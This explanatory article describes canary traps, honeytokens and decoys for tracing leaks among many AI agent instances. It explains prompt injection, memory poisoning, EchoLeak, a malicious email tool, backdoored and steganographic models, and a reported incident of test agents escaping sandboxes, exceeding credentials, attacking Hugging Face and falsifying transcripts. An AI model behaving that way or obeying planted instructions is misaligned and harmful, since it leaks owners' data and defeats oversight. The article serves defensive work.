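# Finding a compromised AI agent among many: canary traps, honeytokens and leak tracing

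## Background: canary traps, honeytokens and fleets of agents

Leak tracing means finding out which of several holders of a secret passed it on. Intelligence services, film studios and election offices have done this for decades, usually by giving each person a slightly different copy of a document, or by planting something false and waiting for someone to use it. People who run AI agents have begun to use both methods.

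Suppose a company runs a thousand copies of one AI agent, and over a week all of them read the same confidential price file in the course of ordinary work. Then a line from the file appears, word for word, on a public web forum. The company now knows it has a leak, but the text doesn't help identify which copy leaked it, because they all read the same line. If all thousand were equally suspect beforehand, each still has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being the source.

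### Agents, instances and fleets

An *agent* here means a language model that acts through tools such as email, a browser or a command line. An *instance* is one running copy of an agent, with its own task, credentials and context. The *context* is the text the model is currently working from, including its instructions, the files it has opened and the replies from its tools. An organisation's *fleet* is all the instances it runs. These instances often share the same model weights, which are the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves.

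An investigator looking for a human leaker can check which suspects had debts or whose writing the leak resembles. These methods are little help with a thousand instances of one model, which write alike because they share weights and have no private lives. The instances do differ in what they read, what their credentials let them access and where they could send information. An instance may also be gone before anyone investigates it, since its context is lost when its task ends unless somebody kept a log.

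An instance can also leak information without any fault in the model that would show up in its other work. *Prompt injection* means hiding instructions in material that an agent reads, which the agent then follows as if they came from its user. Suppose one instance summarises emails from suppliers, and one email contains a sentence, in white type on a white background, telling any AI assistant to open the current price file and paste it into a form at a certain web address. The model receives the user's request and the email as one run of text, and nothing in that format reliably separates instructions from material to be read. If the model complies, the instance opens a file and visits a website that it has permission to access, so its activity looks like ordinary work in the access logs.

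The instances that never opened the email keep behaving honestly, although they are the same model. Any that did open it may also have leaked, so there could be one leaker or forty. The leak could also have come from something other than an instance. A tool that handled the file had access to its contents, and so, perhaps, did a memory store where agents leave notes for later tasks, a router that forwards requests to one model or another, or the company that hosts the model. In this field, *suspect* therefore means anything that could have leaked the item.

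### The canary trap

A *canary trap* gives each suspect a different version of the same information, so that a leaked version points to its recipient. The name comes from Tom Clancy's 1987 novel *Patriot Games*, in which Jack Ryan explains a scheme he devised to find out who leaks classified papers. Each summary paragraph of a paper has six versions, and each numbered copy combines them differently. Ryan says there are 96 copies and over a thousand possible combinations. He does not say how many paragraphs there are, but four would fit, since they would give 6⁴ = 1,296 combinations, while three would give only 216.

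Each of Ryan's 96 papers is a *marked copy*, meaning real or plausible information with a variation unique to one recipient or group. The pattern of variations is that copy's *codeword*. If the versions of each paragraph are numbered 1 to 6, a copy with version 3 of the first paragraph, version 1 of the second, version 6 of the third and version 2 of the fourth has the codeword 3-1-6-2, which no other copy has.

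The trap works only on material that *surfaces*, meaning that a marked copy or other planted material appears where it should not. Often only a fragment surfaces. Ryan says that a reporter who quotes from two or three of the paragraphs reveals which copy leaked, but this slightly overstates how much those paragraphs narrow the search. If the versions are spread evenly over the copies, the number of candidates left is roughly as follows.

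| Paragraphs quoted | Possible patterns | Candidates left among 96 copies | Candidates left among 1,000 instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 16 | about 167 |
| 2 | 36 | 2 or 3 | about 28 |
| 3 | 216 | 1, with care | about 5 |
| 4 | 1,296 | 1 | 1 |

Two paragraphs cannot identify every one of 96 copies, because they allow only 36 combinations of versions. Three can, as long as no two copies have the same versions of three paragraphs. One way to ensure this is to number the versions from 0 to 5, choose the first three freely, and set the fourth to the remainder when their sum is divided by six. Any three paragraphs then determine the other one. This rule gives 216 codewords, enough for Ryan's papers but too few for a fleet of a thousand agents.

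Clancy's scheme would have only partly helped the company with the leaked price file. Four passages with six wordings each would have been enough to give each of the thousand instances its own copy. But only one line surfaced, and if that line contained one of the four passages, it would have narrowed the suspects to about 167 instances.

These calculations also assume that the leaker reproduces the text word for word. Ryan made his paragraphs lurid so that reporters would want to quote them verbatim, and he describes using a thesaurus program to swap synonyms until every copy was unique. A leaker who summarises the text will remove most of these marks, and language models are often used to summarise.

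Clancy coined the name for a method that was already in use. Peter Wright, a former officer of the British security service MI5, wrote in his memoir *Spycatcher*, also from 1987, that the service had used it for years as the "barium meal test", named after the drink that makes a patient's gut visible on an X-ray. In the simplest version, an investigator tells a false secret to only one suspect and waits to see whether it leaks. Coleen Rooney, the wife of an English footballer, did this in 2019 when stories from her private social media account kept reaching the press. She posted invented stories that only one follower could see, and later found them in print.

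This kind of trap fails once recipients share their copies. In 2008 Elon Musk reportedly sent slightly different versions of an email to Tesla's employees to catch a leaker. The company's general counsel then forwarded his own version to the staff, which gave everyone a copy they could leak without being identified. An agent that pastes its marked copy into a shared memory store causes the same problem, even if it means no harm. When leakers deliberately compare their copies to remove or mix the marks, it is called *pooling*.

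"Canary" has other meanings in computing. A benchmark canary string is a unique code in a test file that helps developers keep the file out of training data. A training-data canary is a phrase planted in the training data to measure how much a model memorises. A canary release is the practice of releasing new software to a few users before the rest.

### Honeytokens

Unlike a marked copy, which its recipient has good reason to read, a *honeytoken* is a planted item with no legitimate use, such as a fake key, so any use of it signals a breach.

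The practice predates the word. In August 1986 an intruder broke into the computers of Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California, and the astronomer Clifford Stoll and his colleagues chose to watch him instead of locking him out. Over ten months they saw him attack about 450 computers and get into more than 30. *Stalking the Wily Hacker* (Stoll, 1988) recounts that the intruder never stayed connected long enough for telephone technicians to trace him to an individual telephone, though they could follow the line to a particular German city.

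To keep the intruder connected long enough to trace, Stoll's team wrote several files of fake memos, full of official jargon, about computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence programme. They attached alarms to the files and set the permissions so that only the files' owner and the system manager could open them. The intruder, who had stolen system manager privileges, found the files one day and spent more than an hour on them, which gave the technicians enough time to complete the trace.

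The files also mentioned further documents available by post from a secretary who did not exist. A few months later, someone in the United States unexpectedly wrote to her, asking to join the mailing list and to receive certain classified information. The letter showed that the files' contents had travelled from Germany to a third party in America. No alarm at the laboratory could have detected this, since the alarm showed only that someone was reading the files.

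On 21 February 2003, Augusto Paes de Barros asked on a security mailing list why defenders should use only honeypots, which are decoy computers or networks, when decoy accounts and documents would also serve. He coined the word "honeytokens" for these. Lance Spitzner replied the same day, in the thread *Protocol Anomaly Detection IDS* (Spitzner, 2003), that this was "something I never thought of". By July Spitzner had written about the idea at length in *Honeytokens* (Symantec, 2003). The article points out that the existing definition of a honeypot, a resource "whose value lies in unauthorized or illicit use", does not require it to be a computer.

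Spitzner's best-known example is a hospital database. It may have hundreds of users and millions of records, and rules about who may look at which patient are hard to keep up to date and prone to false alarms. The hospital adds a record for a fictitious patient named John F. Kennedy. No doctor or nurse has a reason to open the record, so anyone who does was probably browsing. Another example is a fake credit card number in a customer database, with a network monitor that searches traffic for the number. Both are easy to set up. Spitzner cautioned that a honeytoken may only indicate unauthorised behaviour and that other tools have to establish intent, since the person who opened the file might be confused.

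The security company Thinkst runs a free service called Canarytokens that generates honeytokens. *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions*, by Lenny Zeltser, explains how to use it. The user picks a type of token, such as a web address, a Word file or a key for Amazon's cloud, and enters an email address for alerts. The service creates the token, and the user leaves it wherever a thief might look. When someone opens the file or tries the key, the service sends an alert with details that vary by token type, such as the time and the network address the attempt came from.

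Some of Zeltser's suggestions already concern AI agents. One is to put a decoy entry for an MCP server in an agent's configuration file (MCP is a common standard for connecting agents to tools). The owner sets the agent not to connect to the decoy, so a connection suggests that an intruder has been reading the file. A *honeytool* applies the same idea to the agent itself. The owner adds a fake tool that no legitimate task requires to the agent's tool list, then watches for calls to it.

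Zeltser also warns that researchers have catalogued features that identify tokens from Thinkst's own servers, and advises anyone facing a sophisticated attacker to consider self-hosting. Such an attacker is an *adaptive adversary*, meaning an attacker or agent that knows marks may be present and changes its behaviour to avoid them.

### That, which and who

A honeytoken shared by everyone shows that something leaked. If the company had put one fake password in its price file, an attempt to log in with it would have been good evidence that the file had leaked, perhaps days before the forum post. But all thousand instances would have remained under suspicion. A mark unique to each recipient shows which copy leaked, though neither method alone shows who was responsible.

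One planted item can do the first two jobs together. Spitzner describes placing a bogus message in the mailboxes of senior managers. It appears to come from the help desk and contains a login for the company's financial server, which is actually a honeypot. Each manager gets a different login, so when somebody uses one, the company learns that an intruder is reading executive email and whose mailbox it is. That manager is the victim, so treating the login as proof of guilt would mean accusing the wrong person.

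A 2026 case in Canada shows that tracing a leak to one copy can fall far short of identifying who leaked it. The province of Alberta gives its list of about 2.9 million voters to political parties and a few other recipients, who may use it only for purposes such as canvassing and fundraising. Elections Alberta's *Unauthorized Use of List of Electors* (2026) explains that each list has features that identify its recipient. The agency's lawyer told a court on 30 April that these features are fake names, according to *Alberta voter info database shut down amidst probes of alleged data breach*, a Canadian Press report reposted by the privacy association FIPA. A separatist group, the Centurion Project, had put a searchable database of voters online. After an anonymous tip, investigators looked through it and matched the fake names to the copy that the Republican Party of Alberta had received in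 2025.

The trap had worked, but the lawyer still could not say how the list had changed hands. He told the judge that a representative of the party might have supplied it, or that someone might have left it on a desk. The Centurion Project said that a third party, which it did not name, had provided the data. The party's leader told the Western Standard that contracted vendors had also had access to the party's copy, as the law allows. The court had to order both organisations to name everyone they had given the list to. This kind of ordinary investigation would have been necessary without any marks, but the marks left far fewer people to ask. Global News' *Alberta proposes new limits, penalties for provincial voter list after privacy breach* (2026) reported that an investigation was still going on in late November.

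The fake names also did not raise the alarm; they sat in the database until a tip led someone to check. Once the agency knew which names to look for, Elections Alberta's *Message to Albertans from the Chief Electoral Officer* (2026) announced that staff would check incoming petitions for them. An invented voter cannot sign a petition, so the names also serve as honeytokens there.

Getting from *which* copy leaked to *who* was responsible is usually harder with agents than with people. Suppose the company had marked each copy of its price file, and the line on the forum matched the copy that instance 417 received. Instance 417 might have sent it out, but a tool it called might also have kept the text, or another instance might have found the copy in a shared folder. Blaming instance 417 on the mark alone risks a *false accusation*, which means naming a suspect that did not leak. If the logs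 confirm that instance 417 pasted the file into a web form, and it did so because of instructions in an email, the person responsible is whoever wrote the email. Shutting down instance 417 would leave that email in the inbox, where the next instance could read it.

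## Listing the suspects and what each can read

Before planting any bait, an investigator lists everything that could have leaked the item, what each suspect can read, and how each could send information out. This list alone can shorten the search. It also shows which suspects the investigator could not tell apart using any ordinary leak, and planting bait may be worth the work for those.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) gives five conditions for an agent to leak a secret: access to the secret, something that triggers the behaviour, authority to act, a permitted route out, and someone at the other end who can receive and decode the result. Removing any one prevents the leak. An investigator usually can't see the trigger or the receiver, but can look up access, authority and routes out in the system's settings before anything has leaked.

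### A worked table

Suppose the company whose price file leaked runs four instances in one office. A handles purchasing, B handles sales, C answers customers' questions and D sorts incoming requests. B, C and D keep notes about customers in a shared memory. A document reader opens files and web pages for A and returns their text. An email tool sends messages for B and C. One outside provider runs the model for all four instances, so it receives everything they read.

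| Suspect | Price file | Supplier contracts | Customer list | Ways out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instance A, purchasing | yes | yes | no | web addresses it asks the document reader to open |
| Instance B, sales | yes | no | yes | email tool, shared memory |
| Instance C, support | no | no | yes | email tool, shared memory |
| Instance D, sorting | no | no | yes | shared memory |
| Shared memory | no | no | yes | any instance that reads it |
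| Document reader | yes | yes | no | its own internet connection |
| Email tool | yes | no | yes | its own internet connection |
| Model provider | yes | yes | yes | its own network |

If the supplier contracts leak, the company has three suspects: A, the document reader and the provider. If the customer list leaks, it has six. If two items leak and the company assumes a single leaker, only the suspects that could read both remain. For example, if the price file and the customer list both leak, the remaining suspects are B, the email tool and the provider.

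Some suspects have identical rows. A's row matches the document reader's, and B's matches the email tool's, with two readable items in each. C, D and the shared memory can read only the customer list. These three items can't separate suspects whose rows match. The provider can read everything the others can, so it stays on the list whichever items surface. A missing item doesn't clear anyone either, because a thief may publish only part of what it has. If only the customer list appears, for example, B is still a suspect.

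Marked copies can distinguish some of the suspects. If C and D receive different versions of the customer list and C's version leaks, D is cleared unless C saved its copy to the shared memory. But marking A's files doesn't show whether A or the document reader leaked them, because both handle the same marked copy.

The last column also needs care, because one instance may be able to act through another. D remains a suspect even though it has no email tool. It can leave a note in the shared memory, and the note could contain an instruction that C then follows.

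Access also changes as the instances work. If B saves a note to the shared memory that quotes the price file, then C, D and the memory all hold prices, and the number of suspects for that file rises from five to all eight. A table built only from permissions would miss this, so the investigator also needs a record of what each instance read and wrote.

### Four places a compromise can sit

The table shows who could have passed an item on, but the investigator also needs to know what went wrong. The fault may lie in one instance, a tool that several instances share, an outside service, or the model weights. Matsuoka points out that different causes can leave the same trail of tool calls but require different evidence and repairs.

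**One instance.** Injected text normally disappears with the context of the instance that read it, unless the instance stores it. Matsuoka describes the AgentPoison experiment, which planted malicious records in the memory or reference material of three kinds of agent. The attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time on average, although the planted records made up less than 0.1% of the store. If several instances share the memory, each one that retrieves the record can start leaking. Restarting the instance will not help while the record remains.

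EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an outsider extract confidential text by injecting instructions through an email. Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the attack in *EchoLeak*. The outsider sends an employee an email with instructions worded like an ordinary business request. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, Copilot retrieves the email along with internal files and follows the instructions. Its answer includes an image whose web address contains the confidential text. The employee's software automatically fetches the image through a Microsoft Teams service that the security settings trusted, which sends the text to the attacker. The employee does not have to click on anything. Researchers at the security company Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025 and told Microsoft privately. Microsoft fixed it in May, and both companies made it public on 11 June.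 Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack.

If someone had used this attack, a different mark in each employee's files would probably have identified whose Copilot session leaked. This inference assumes that the leaked text surfaced somewhere the company could see, since at first it would have existed only in the attacker's server log. The mark would not have identified the email that carried the attack. To find that email, the company would have needed a record of what Copilot had retrieved for that answer, because the attacker's instructions told Copilot not to mention it.

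**A shared tool.** A malicious tool can take information from every instance that uses it. On 15 September 2025, a developer uploaded a package called postmark-mcp to npm, a public repository of JavaScript code. It imitated a genuine tool for sending email through the service Postmark. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the malicious version, 1.0.16, to 17 September. A line added in that version sent the developer a blind copy of every email. The security company Koi discovered this after its automated scanner flagged a change in the package's behaviour. The package had 1,643 downloads, according to The Hacker News (2025), and the developer has since deleted it.

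We can also infer that if a company had put a different mark in each instance's emails, any mark that surfaced would have identified an instance that had done nothing wrong. A single mark would have thrown suspicion on the sender, or on the customer who received the message. Marks from several senders would have been more useful, because the investigator could then look for what the senders had in common. In the worked table, marks from both B and C would suggest that the leak came from the email tool, the shared memory or the provider. The company might not have needed marks, because Postmark told users of the fake package to check their email logs, where the same unknown address on every message would probably have stood out.

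**An outside service.** A company can inspect a tool it installs, as Koi's researchers did with postmark-mcp, but it usually cannot inspect the systems of its model provider or an outside router. If someone steals the text there, the company's instances still behave normally and their logs show nothing unusual.

If the fault is in the **model weights**, every instance that runs them has it, so searching for a single leaker is the wrong aim. Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, built such a model in an experiment called Back-Reveal. In their scenario, an attacker takes an open model, trains it further and publishes it as a specialist assistant, for example for medical questions. The extra training makes the model respond to certain ordinary combinations of words in a user's question by looking up what the agent's memory holds about the user and hiding it in a web request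 that resembles a search. The model then answers the question as usual.

Zhang and Pei tested three open models in three subject areas, and the trigger words set off the hidden behaviour more than 94% of the time. With triggers of two or three words, false activations stayed below 0.3%. Scores on a general test of conversation quality fell by less than 1%, so a buyer comparing models would have seen little reason for concern. The experiment, which used invented user profiles and isolated tools, shows that such a backdoor can work but does not measure how many published models contain one. Matsuoka, whose paper is nicknamed "Order 66", discusses the results.

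Suppose the company's thousand instances all ran a model like this, each with its own marked price file. The first mark to surface would belong to an instance that happened to receive a question with the trigger words. If the company shut down that instance and started another from the same weights, the new one would leak in the same way when it received a similar question.

A different trigger could make the whole fleet leak at once. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) describes an experiment called SilentCall, in which agents behave correctly until the system date reaches a chosen year. After that, they add a second tool call that sends out credentials in at least 99.6% of triggered requests. Marks from many instances might then surface at about the same time. If those instances shared no tool, memory or source document, the weights would become a leading suspect, along with the provider that runs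 them. A company that uses two models could also check whether every leaking instance runs the same one. If so, withdrawing that model would make more sense than replacing instances one by one.

**One case crosses the categories.** In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The tests measured how well the agents could attack software, in sandboxes meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's technical report recounts that from 8 July agents got out through a flaw in the server that supplied their software packages. They found login tokens that Hugging Face users had exposed online, and between 11 and 13 July they used malicious datasets to compromise parts of the company's production systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the discovery to AI-assisted monitoring, but on 16 July the company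 still did not know which model had powered the attack. On 19 July an alert about other activity led OpenAI to investigate its own agents. The next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials after the break-in.

The matching credentials served as a mark, although nobody had planted them for that purpose. A decoy credential on a Hugging Face server might have raised an alarm when the agents tried it and shown which server they had searched, but by itself it would not have connected the attack to OpenAI. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. One agent posted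 14 working tokens there for the others to use. If each OpenAI agent had been given differently marked data, a mark could have identified the agent that first received a piece of data, while missing hundreds of others that picked it up from the board. These effects of a decoy and of marked data are inferences.

The case also does not fit a single diagnosis. Matsuoka classes it as neither a hidden backdoor nor a prompt injection into the attacking model. OpenAI found that training had reinforced some of the behaviour, including the use of improvised channels, so the tendency was partly in the weights. But the agents that took part also came across messages from other agents, and many had tasks they could not solve as intended.

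### Separate identities come first

The worked table has a row for each instance, but a company can fill in those rows only if its systems can distinguish the instances. If all four share a login, the file server records the same name whichever instance opens a file. The four rows then merge into one that shows access to all three items, just like the model provider's row.

Each instance therefore needs its own identity and credentials. The company can issue these when the instance starts, limit them to the files and tools its task requires, and cancel them when the task ends. The company can then trace each access record to one instance and one task and, if something goes wrong, cut off that instance without stopping the other 999.

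Marked copies depend on this too, because a file server must identify the instance requesting a file before it can supply that instance's version. With a shared login, the server would either give every instance the same copy or have no reliable record of which instance received which copy.

OpenAI had given many of its test agents shared credentials for the package server. The agents used them to write on the message board, and some later exploited a flaw that let them use the credentials to gain administrator access. OpenAI removed the credentials from new research workloads on 5 and 6 July, before the Hugging Face attack, but agents soon found other ways in.

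The agents signed many of their messages, but with names they had chosen themselves. To identify the writers, Wijk and colleagues traced messages to the transcripts of the agents that sent them. From a random sample of 100 messages, they concluded that the agents whose transcripts they held were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. However, most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts had gaps, so together they recorded only a little over 90% of what agents did there. The whole investigation took six days on site and about $400,000 in credits for the AI model that helped with the analysis. Reliable identities on the message board would have made at least the tracing much easier.

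### What logs can settle without bait

For each instance, a useful log records the files it opens, what it reads from and writes to memory, its tool calls and their contents, and its outgoing network requests. The log should be kept where the instance cannot change it, since Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts.

With such logs, the company could search for every instance that had read the line later posted on the forum. If only 12 of the thousand had opened the price file, the company could rule out the other 988 unless they had received the contents some other way. The investigator could then check what those 12 had sent out. In the Back-Reveal experiment, for instance, a tool log would show a memory lookup followed by a request to an unfamiliar server. *Model-as-a-Trojan* also reports that monitoring tool calls can catch SilentCall.

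A search for the leaked words can fail when an instance has encoded or paraphrased them. In the TrojanStego experiment, which Matsuoka describes, models trained for the purpose hid 32-bit secrets in ordinary-looking text with 87% accuracy. Such a model's tool calls need not contain anything suspicious, and an investigator could have the complete text in the log without recognising that it carried a secret.

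*Information-flow tracking* deals with part of this problem by attaching labels to data that stay with it as it moves. CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, splits the work between two models. One takes the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The other reads untrusted material, such as emails, but cannot use tools. Ordinary software then runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks the rules before each tool call. A hidden instruction in a supplier's email might still distort the summary, but it could not add a step that opens the price file.

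FIDES, a Microsoft design from the same year, labels data by how confidential and how trustworthy it is. Once an agent has read a confidential file, FIDES labels whatever the agent produces from that context as confidential too, and can block any call that would send it to an unauthorised recipient. FIDES can also keep a document out of the agent's context until the agent needs it, so that one confidential document does not make all of the agent's output confidential.

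A label can survive rewording that would destroy a mark. If an instance summarises the price file, the summary inherits the file's label, even if it shares no sentence with the original. The investigator can check which outgoing calls could have depended on the file. This may produce too many suspects, because an agent that read the file in the morning might still carry the label when it writes an unrelated email in the afternoon. Tracking also stops when the text reaches a system that does not maintain the labels.

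Logs are also useful only if somebody acts on them. On 27 June, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual network activity, and staff traced it to agents using the package server as a message board. The on-call team decided the test did not need to stop. OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring and is adding what it calls "deception-based tripwires", which would give it another kind of alert.

Marks are most useful for tracing leaks through systems the defender can't log. In the worked table, the company can keep full logs for its four instances and the shared memory, but it may never see what the document reader, the email service or the model provider does with the text it receives. Suppose a price file with A's codeword surfaces, and the logs show that A's copy went only to the document reader and the provider, with nothing hidden in the web addresses A requested. The mark rules out the suspects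 that handled only B's copy, and the logs make A an unlikely source. To tell the remaining two suspects apart, the company could send a new file directly to the document reader without letting any instance open it. The provider would never receive that file, so if it surfaced, the document reader would be the main suspect.

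## Making and placing the bait

To test the document reader with a file of its own, the company has to include something it would recognise later, such as a fake password, a web address that appears nowhere else, or an invented project name. Each kind of bait alerts the company differently, and some interfere with honest work.

| Bait | What raises the alarm, and who sees it | What it survives | Cost to honest work |
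|---|---|---|---|
| Working key to an empty account | Someone tries the key, and the service that issued it records the attempt | Copying and usually translation, but rarely a summary | Low, unless an honest agent tries every key it finds |
| Unique web address or hostname | Someone opens or looks it up, and whoever runs that server sees the request | Copying and usually translation, but rarely a summary | Many false alarms |
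| Decoy document | Someone opens it, and whoever runs the file server sees the access | An alarm on opening does not depend on the text surviving | Clutter, and stray hits in searches |
| False but harmless fact | Someone has to notice it outside the company | Copying, translation and some summaries | Highest, because people and agents may believe it |
| Variation in a true document | Someone has to find the leaked text and compare it with the copies | Copying, but rarely translation or a summary | Low, if every version is true |

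### What each kind can do

A decoy key should be a genuine key to an empty account, so that the service recognises it and can report its use. A made-up password only produces an error when a thief tries it, and the company learns of the attempt only if someone is watching failed logins at that service. *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions* suggests leaving an Amazon cloud key in a file that looks like an old backup of real credentials. The alert can take 2 to 30 minutes to arrive because it passes through Amazon's activity logs first, and a short-lived agent instance could finish its task and shut down before then.

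Someone who steals files only to read them will never try the key. A web address may detect this kind of thief, since software that reads the stolen file may follow the link automatically. A unique hostname can alert the defender even earlier, because a computer looks up the name before it connects. But web addresses cause the most false alarms of any bait, according to the same guide, because people click on them and programs that test code or index documents fetch every address they find.

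A decoy document can carry several alarms. *Baiting Inside Attackers Using Decoy Documents* (Bowen, Hershkop and colleagues, 2009) describes a system with four. The file contacts a server when it is opened. A scanner on the computer can spot a hidden marker when the file loads into memory, and a network monitor can spot the same marker as the file leaves. The document also contains fake logins, which set off the fourth alarm when someone tries them. With AI agents, the first alarm is the least dependable, because a tool that extracts the text without displaying the page may never trigger it. The fake logins work however the agent reads the file. Tracebit, which sells decoy files, recommends them for services such as Confluence and Salesforce, where the ordinary logs may not have enough detail to reveal an intruder looking around.

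A false fact can survive rewriting that would destroy the other kinds of mark, because it is part of the meaning rather than the wording. Suppose the document reader's file mentions that the company calls next year's price review "Project Larkspur". If a trade newsletter in another language later refers to the Larkspur review, the mark has survived both translation and summary. This triggers no alert, though, so someone has to be reading the newsletter, just as someone had to search the Alberta database for the fake voters.

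Variations in a true document do the least harm, provided that every version is accurate. For example, the company could put a different contact email address in each instance's copy of the price file, with all the addresses delivering to the same inbox. Every address works, so the variation misleads no honest reader, and if a stranger writes to one, the company can tell which copy the stranger's information came from.

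One newer bait works only on language models. Researchers at the security company Sysdig left a file in a vulnerable system containing an instruction for any model that read it to repeat a hidden marker. The company's Crystal Morin told Mascellino (2026), for *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure to Plant Decoys Inside Networks*, that every AI-driven attacker they tracked did so. A human attacker opened the file twice, recognised the bait and moved on. The result would be harder to interpret inside a company's own fleet, because an honest instance might also open the file and obey it. That would show that the instance follows planted instructions, but not that it had leaked anything.

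### Properties of a good decoy

Bowen and colleagues give seven properties, with a definition of each that an investigator could in principle measure.

- **Believable:** an attacker who receives one decoy and one real document, and has to pick the real one, does no better than a coin toss.
- **Enticing:** the attacker is as likely to choose the decoy as a document of the kind they came for.
- **Conspicuous:** the attacker needs few steps to find it. A file on the desktop needs none.
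- **Detectable:** touching it raises an alert, ideally every time.
- **Variable:** an attacker who has already seen all the earlier decoys still does no better than a coin toss on the next one.
- **Non-interfering:** honest users reach their real documents as reliably as they did before.
- **Differentiable:** an honest user who takes the coin-toss test always picks correctly.

Bowen and colleagues point out that a decoy need not score well on all of these. If opening the file is enough to raise the alarm, an interesting file name matters more than convincing contents. They tried this on people by posting logins for some poorly protected machines on web forums. In the first week, 20 visitors arrived, and almost all of them looked at decoys with names like "stolen passwords" among the first few files they viewed. Five set off an alarm by using fake credentials or changing the password on a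 decoy account. An unknown number of the 20 were merely curious, so the 15 who set off no alarm were not all attackers that the decoys missed.

The last property is hard to achieve in a fleet of agents. A person can remember which of their own files are fake, but an honest instance and a compromised one are the same model reading the same text. Any hint in a file that warns the honest instance will also warn the compromised one. The company therefore has to keep whatever distinguishes a decoy outside the text. One way is to switch off a decoy tool's connection in the agent's settings, although an attacker who can read the settings will see that it is off.

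Variety matters more as the number of decoys grows. If the company fills a thousand decoy files from one template, an attacker who identifies one can search for its fixed sentences and find the rest.

### What official guidance advises

On 16 September 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Using Cyber Decoys to Strengthen Detection and Response*, a voluntary 22-page guide. It is the agency's first on the subject, according to *CISA promotes a fresh way to deter cyberattackers* (Starks, 2026). The guide defines honeytokens much as Spitzner did. It assumes that intruders will eventually get in and focuses on catching them afterwards, especially those who look like ordinary users because they use stolen but valid logins.

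CISA rates honeytokens as low in complexity and honeypots as medium to high, and suggests that small teams start with honeytokens. Zorz (2026), in *CISA wants critical infrastructure orgs and smaller security teams to start using cyber decoys*, lists some of CISA's examples: a fake administrator's login, a decoy folder on an executive's desktop, and a bogus spreadsheet called "Project_Metrics.xlsx" on a shared drive. CISA also recommends "breadcrumbs", such as a mention in a document or a saved connection, which lead an intruder towards the decoy. According to CISA, a good tripwire fits the attacks the organisation expects, is distinct from normal behaviour, shows up in existing monitoring, and comes with a response plan. An attacker must not be able to use the decoy to reach real systems.

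That warning matters for an AI agent, which may try a decoy key simply because its task has stalled. The account behind the key should have no permissions, so that the worst result is a false alarm.

Few organisations have to use decoys. Zeltser (2026), in *Is Cyber Deception a Must-Have This Time?*, had not seen them required in major security frameworks, contracts or insurance policies. The standard American catalogue of security controls does include one for decoys. Its text, reproduced in Open Security Architecture's *SC-26 Decoys*, calls for isolating decoys from working systems and notes that some uses may need a lawyer's advice first. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has run a trial with 121 organisations and 14 suppliers. It found, among other things, that alerts without enough data and context produce noise, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception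 Guidance*.

### Making fake credentials that pass for real

A company with a thousand instances may want several thousand fake keys, which it needs software to make. Keys made from simple templates tend to be recognizable as fakes because they have a repeated prefix, the wrong length or characters that are too evenly mixed. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (Chauhan and Revankar, 2026) describes a generator called DP-HONEY that learns from real credentials instead.

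For each format, such as one provider's access keys, DP-HONEY counts how often each two-character sequence appears in a collection of real examples. It then adds random noise to this table of counts and uses the noisy table to generate new strings. The noise protects privacy by limiting how much any single real key can affect the table, so that someone who obtains the table learns little about any one key. It does not guarantee that the fakes look real, and Chauhan and Revankar test that separately. They check the format, the mix of characters, the likelihood of each adjacent pair and the runs of digits, and train a small neural network to tell real from fake.

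Some credentials end in a checksum, which is a few characters calculated from all the others. A generator that uses only a table of adjacent character pairs will almost always get the checksum wrong, so the software has to calculate it as a separate step.

In Chauhan and Revankar's prototype, the fake credentials sit in the agent's context, where an injected instruction might lead the model to reveal them, and a detector scans the agent's replies for them. The chance of catching a leak has two parts. Suppose the context shows *m* real credentials and *k* fake ones, and an attacker who can't tell them apart takes one at random. There are *m* + *k* to choose from, so the chance of taking a fake is *k*/(*m* + *k*). The detector then misses a leaked fake with probability *b*, and catches it with probability 1 − *b*. Multiplying the two gives

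chance of detection = *k*/(*m* + *k*) × (1 − *b*)

With two real credentials, eight fakes and a miss rate of 5%, the chance of detecting the leak is 8/10 × 0.95 = 0.76. Each added fake raises the chance by less than the one before. Reaching 0.90 would take 36 fakes, and no number of fakes can raise the chance above 0.95, because only one credential leaks and the detector has one chance to spot it.

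An attacker who takes more than one credential is easier to catch. Only one of the 45 possible pairs in this example has two real credentials. If the detector's misses are independent, the chance of catching an attacker who takes a random pair rises to about 0.96.

This assumes that the attacker picks at random. An attacker who can rule out six of the eight fakes picks from two real and two fake credentials, and the chance of detection falls to 2/4 × 0.95, or about 0.48. An attacker who learns from a note in the context which key opens the customer database will take that one, and the chance of detection falls to zero however many fakes the company has planted.

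The safest option is to keep all real credentials out of the context. In the prototype, the software that runs the tools holds the credentials and supplies them when needed. If no real credential is visible, *m* is zero, any credential that leaks from the context is fake, and the formula gives 0.95.

The detector reads only the agent's written replies, so it would miss an instance that put a fake key into a web request. Chauhan and Revankar call credentials passed directly to tools a severe blind spot, since agents mostly use credentials that way. This is another reason to use working keys to empty accounts where possible, because the service that issued the key can still raise the alarm if the thief tries it. Chauhan and Revankar's test set was also small, and measured detection rates vary widely with the kind of attack.

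### How long a mark has to be

Two random letters or digits are enough to give each of a thousand instances a different mark. There are 62 possible characters (26 capitals, 26 small letters and 10 digits), so two of them give 62² = 3,844 combinations. The extra characters in a longer mark prevent accidental matches.

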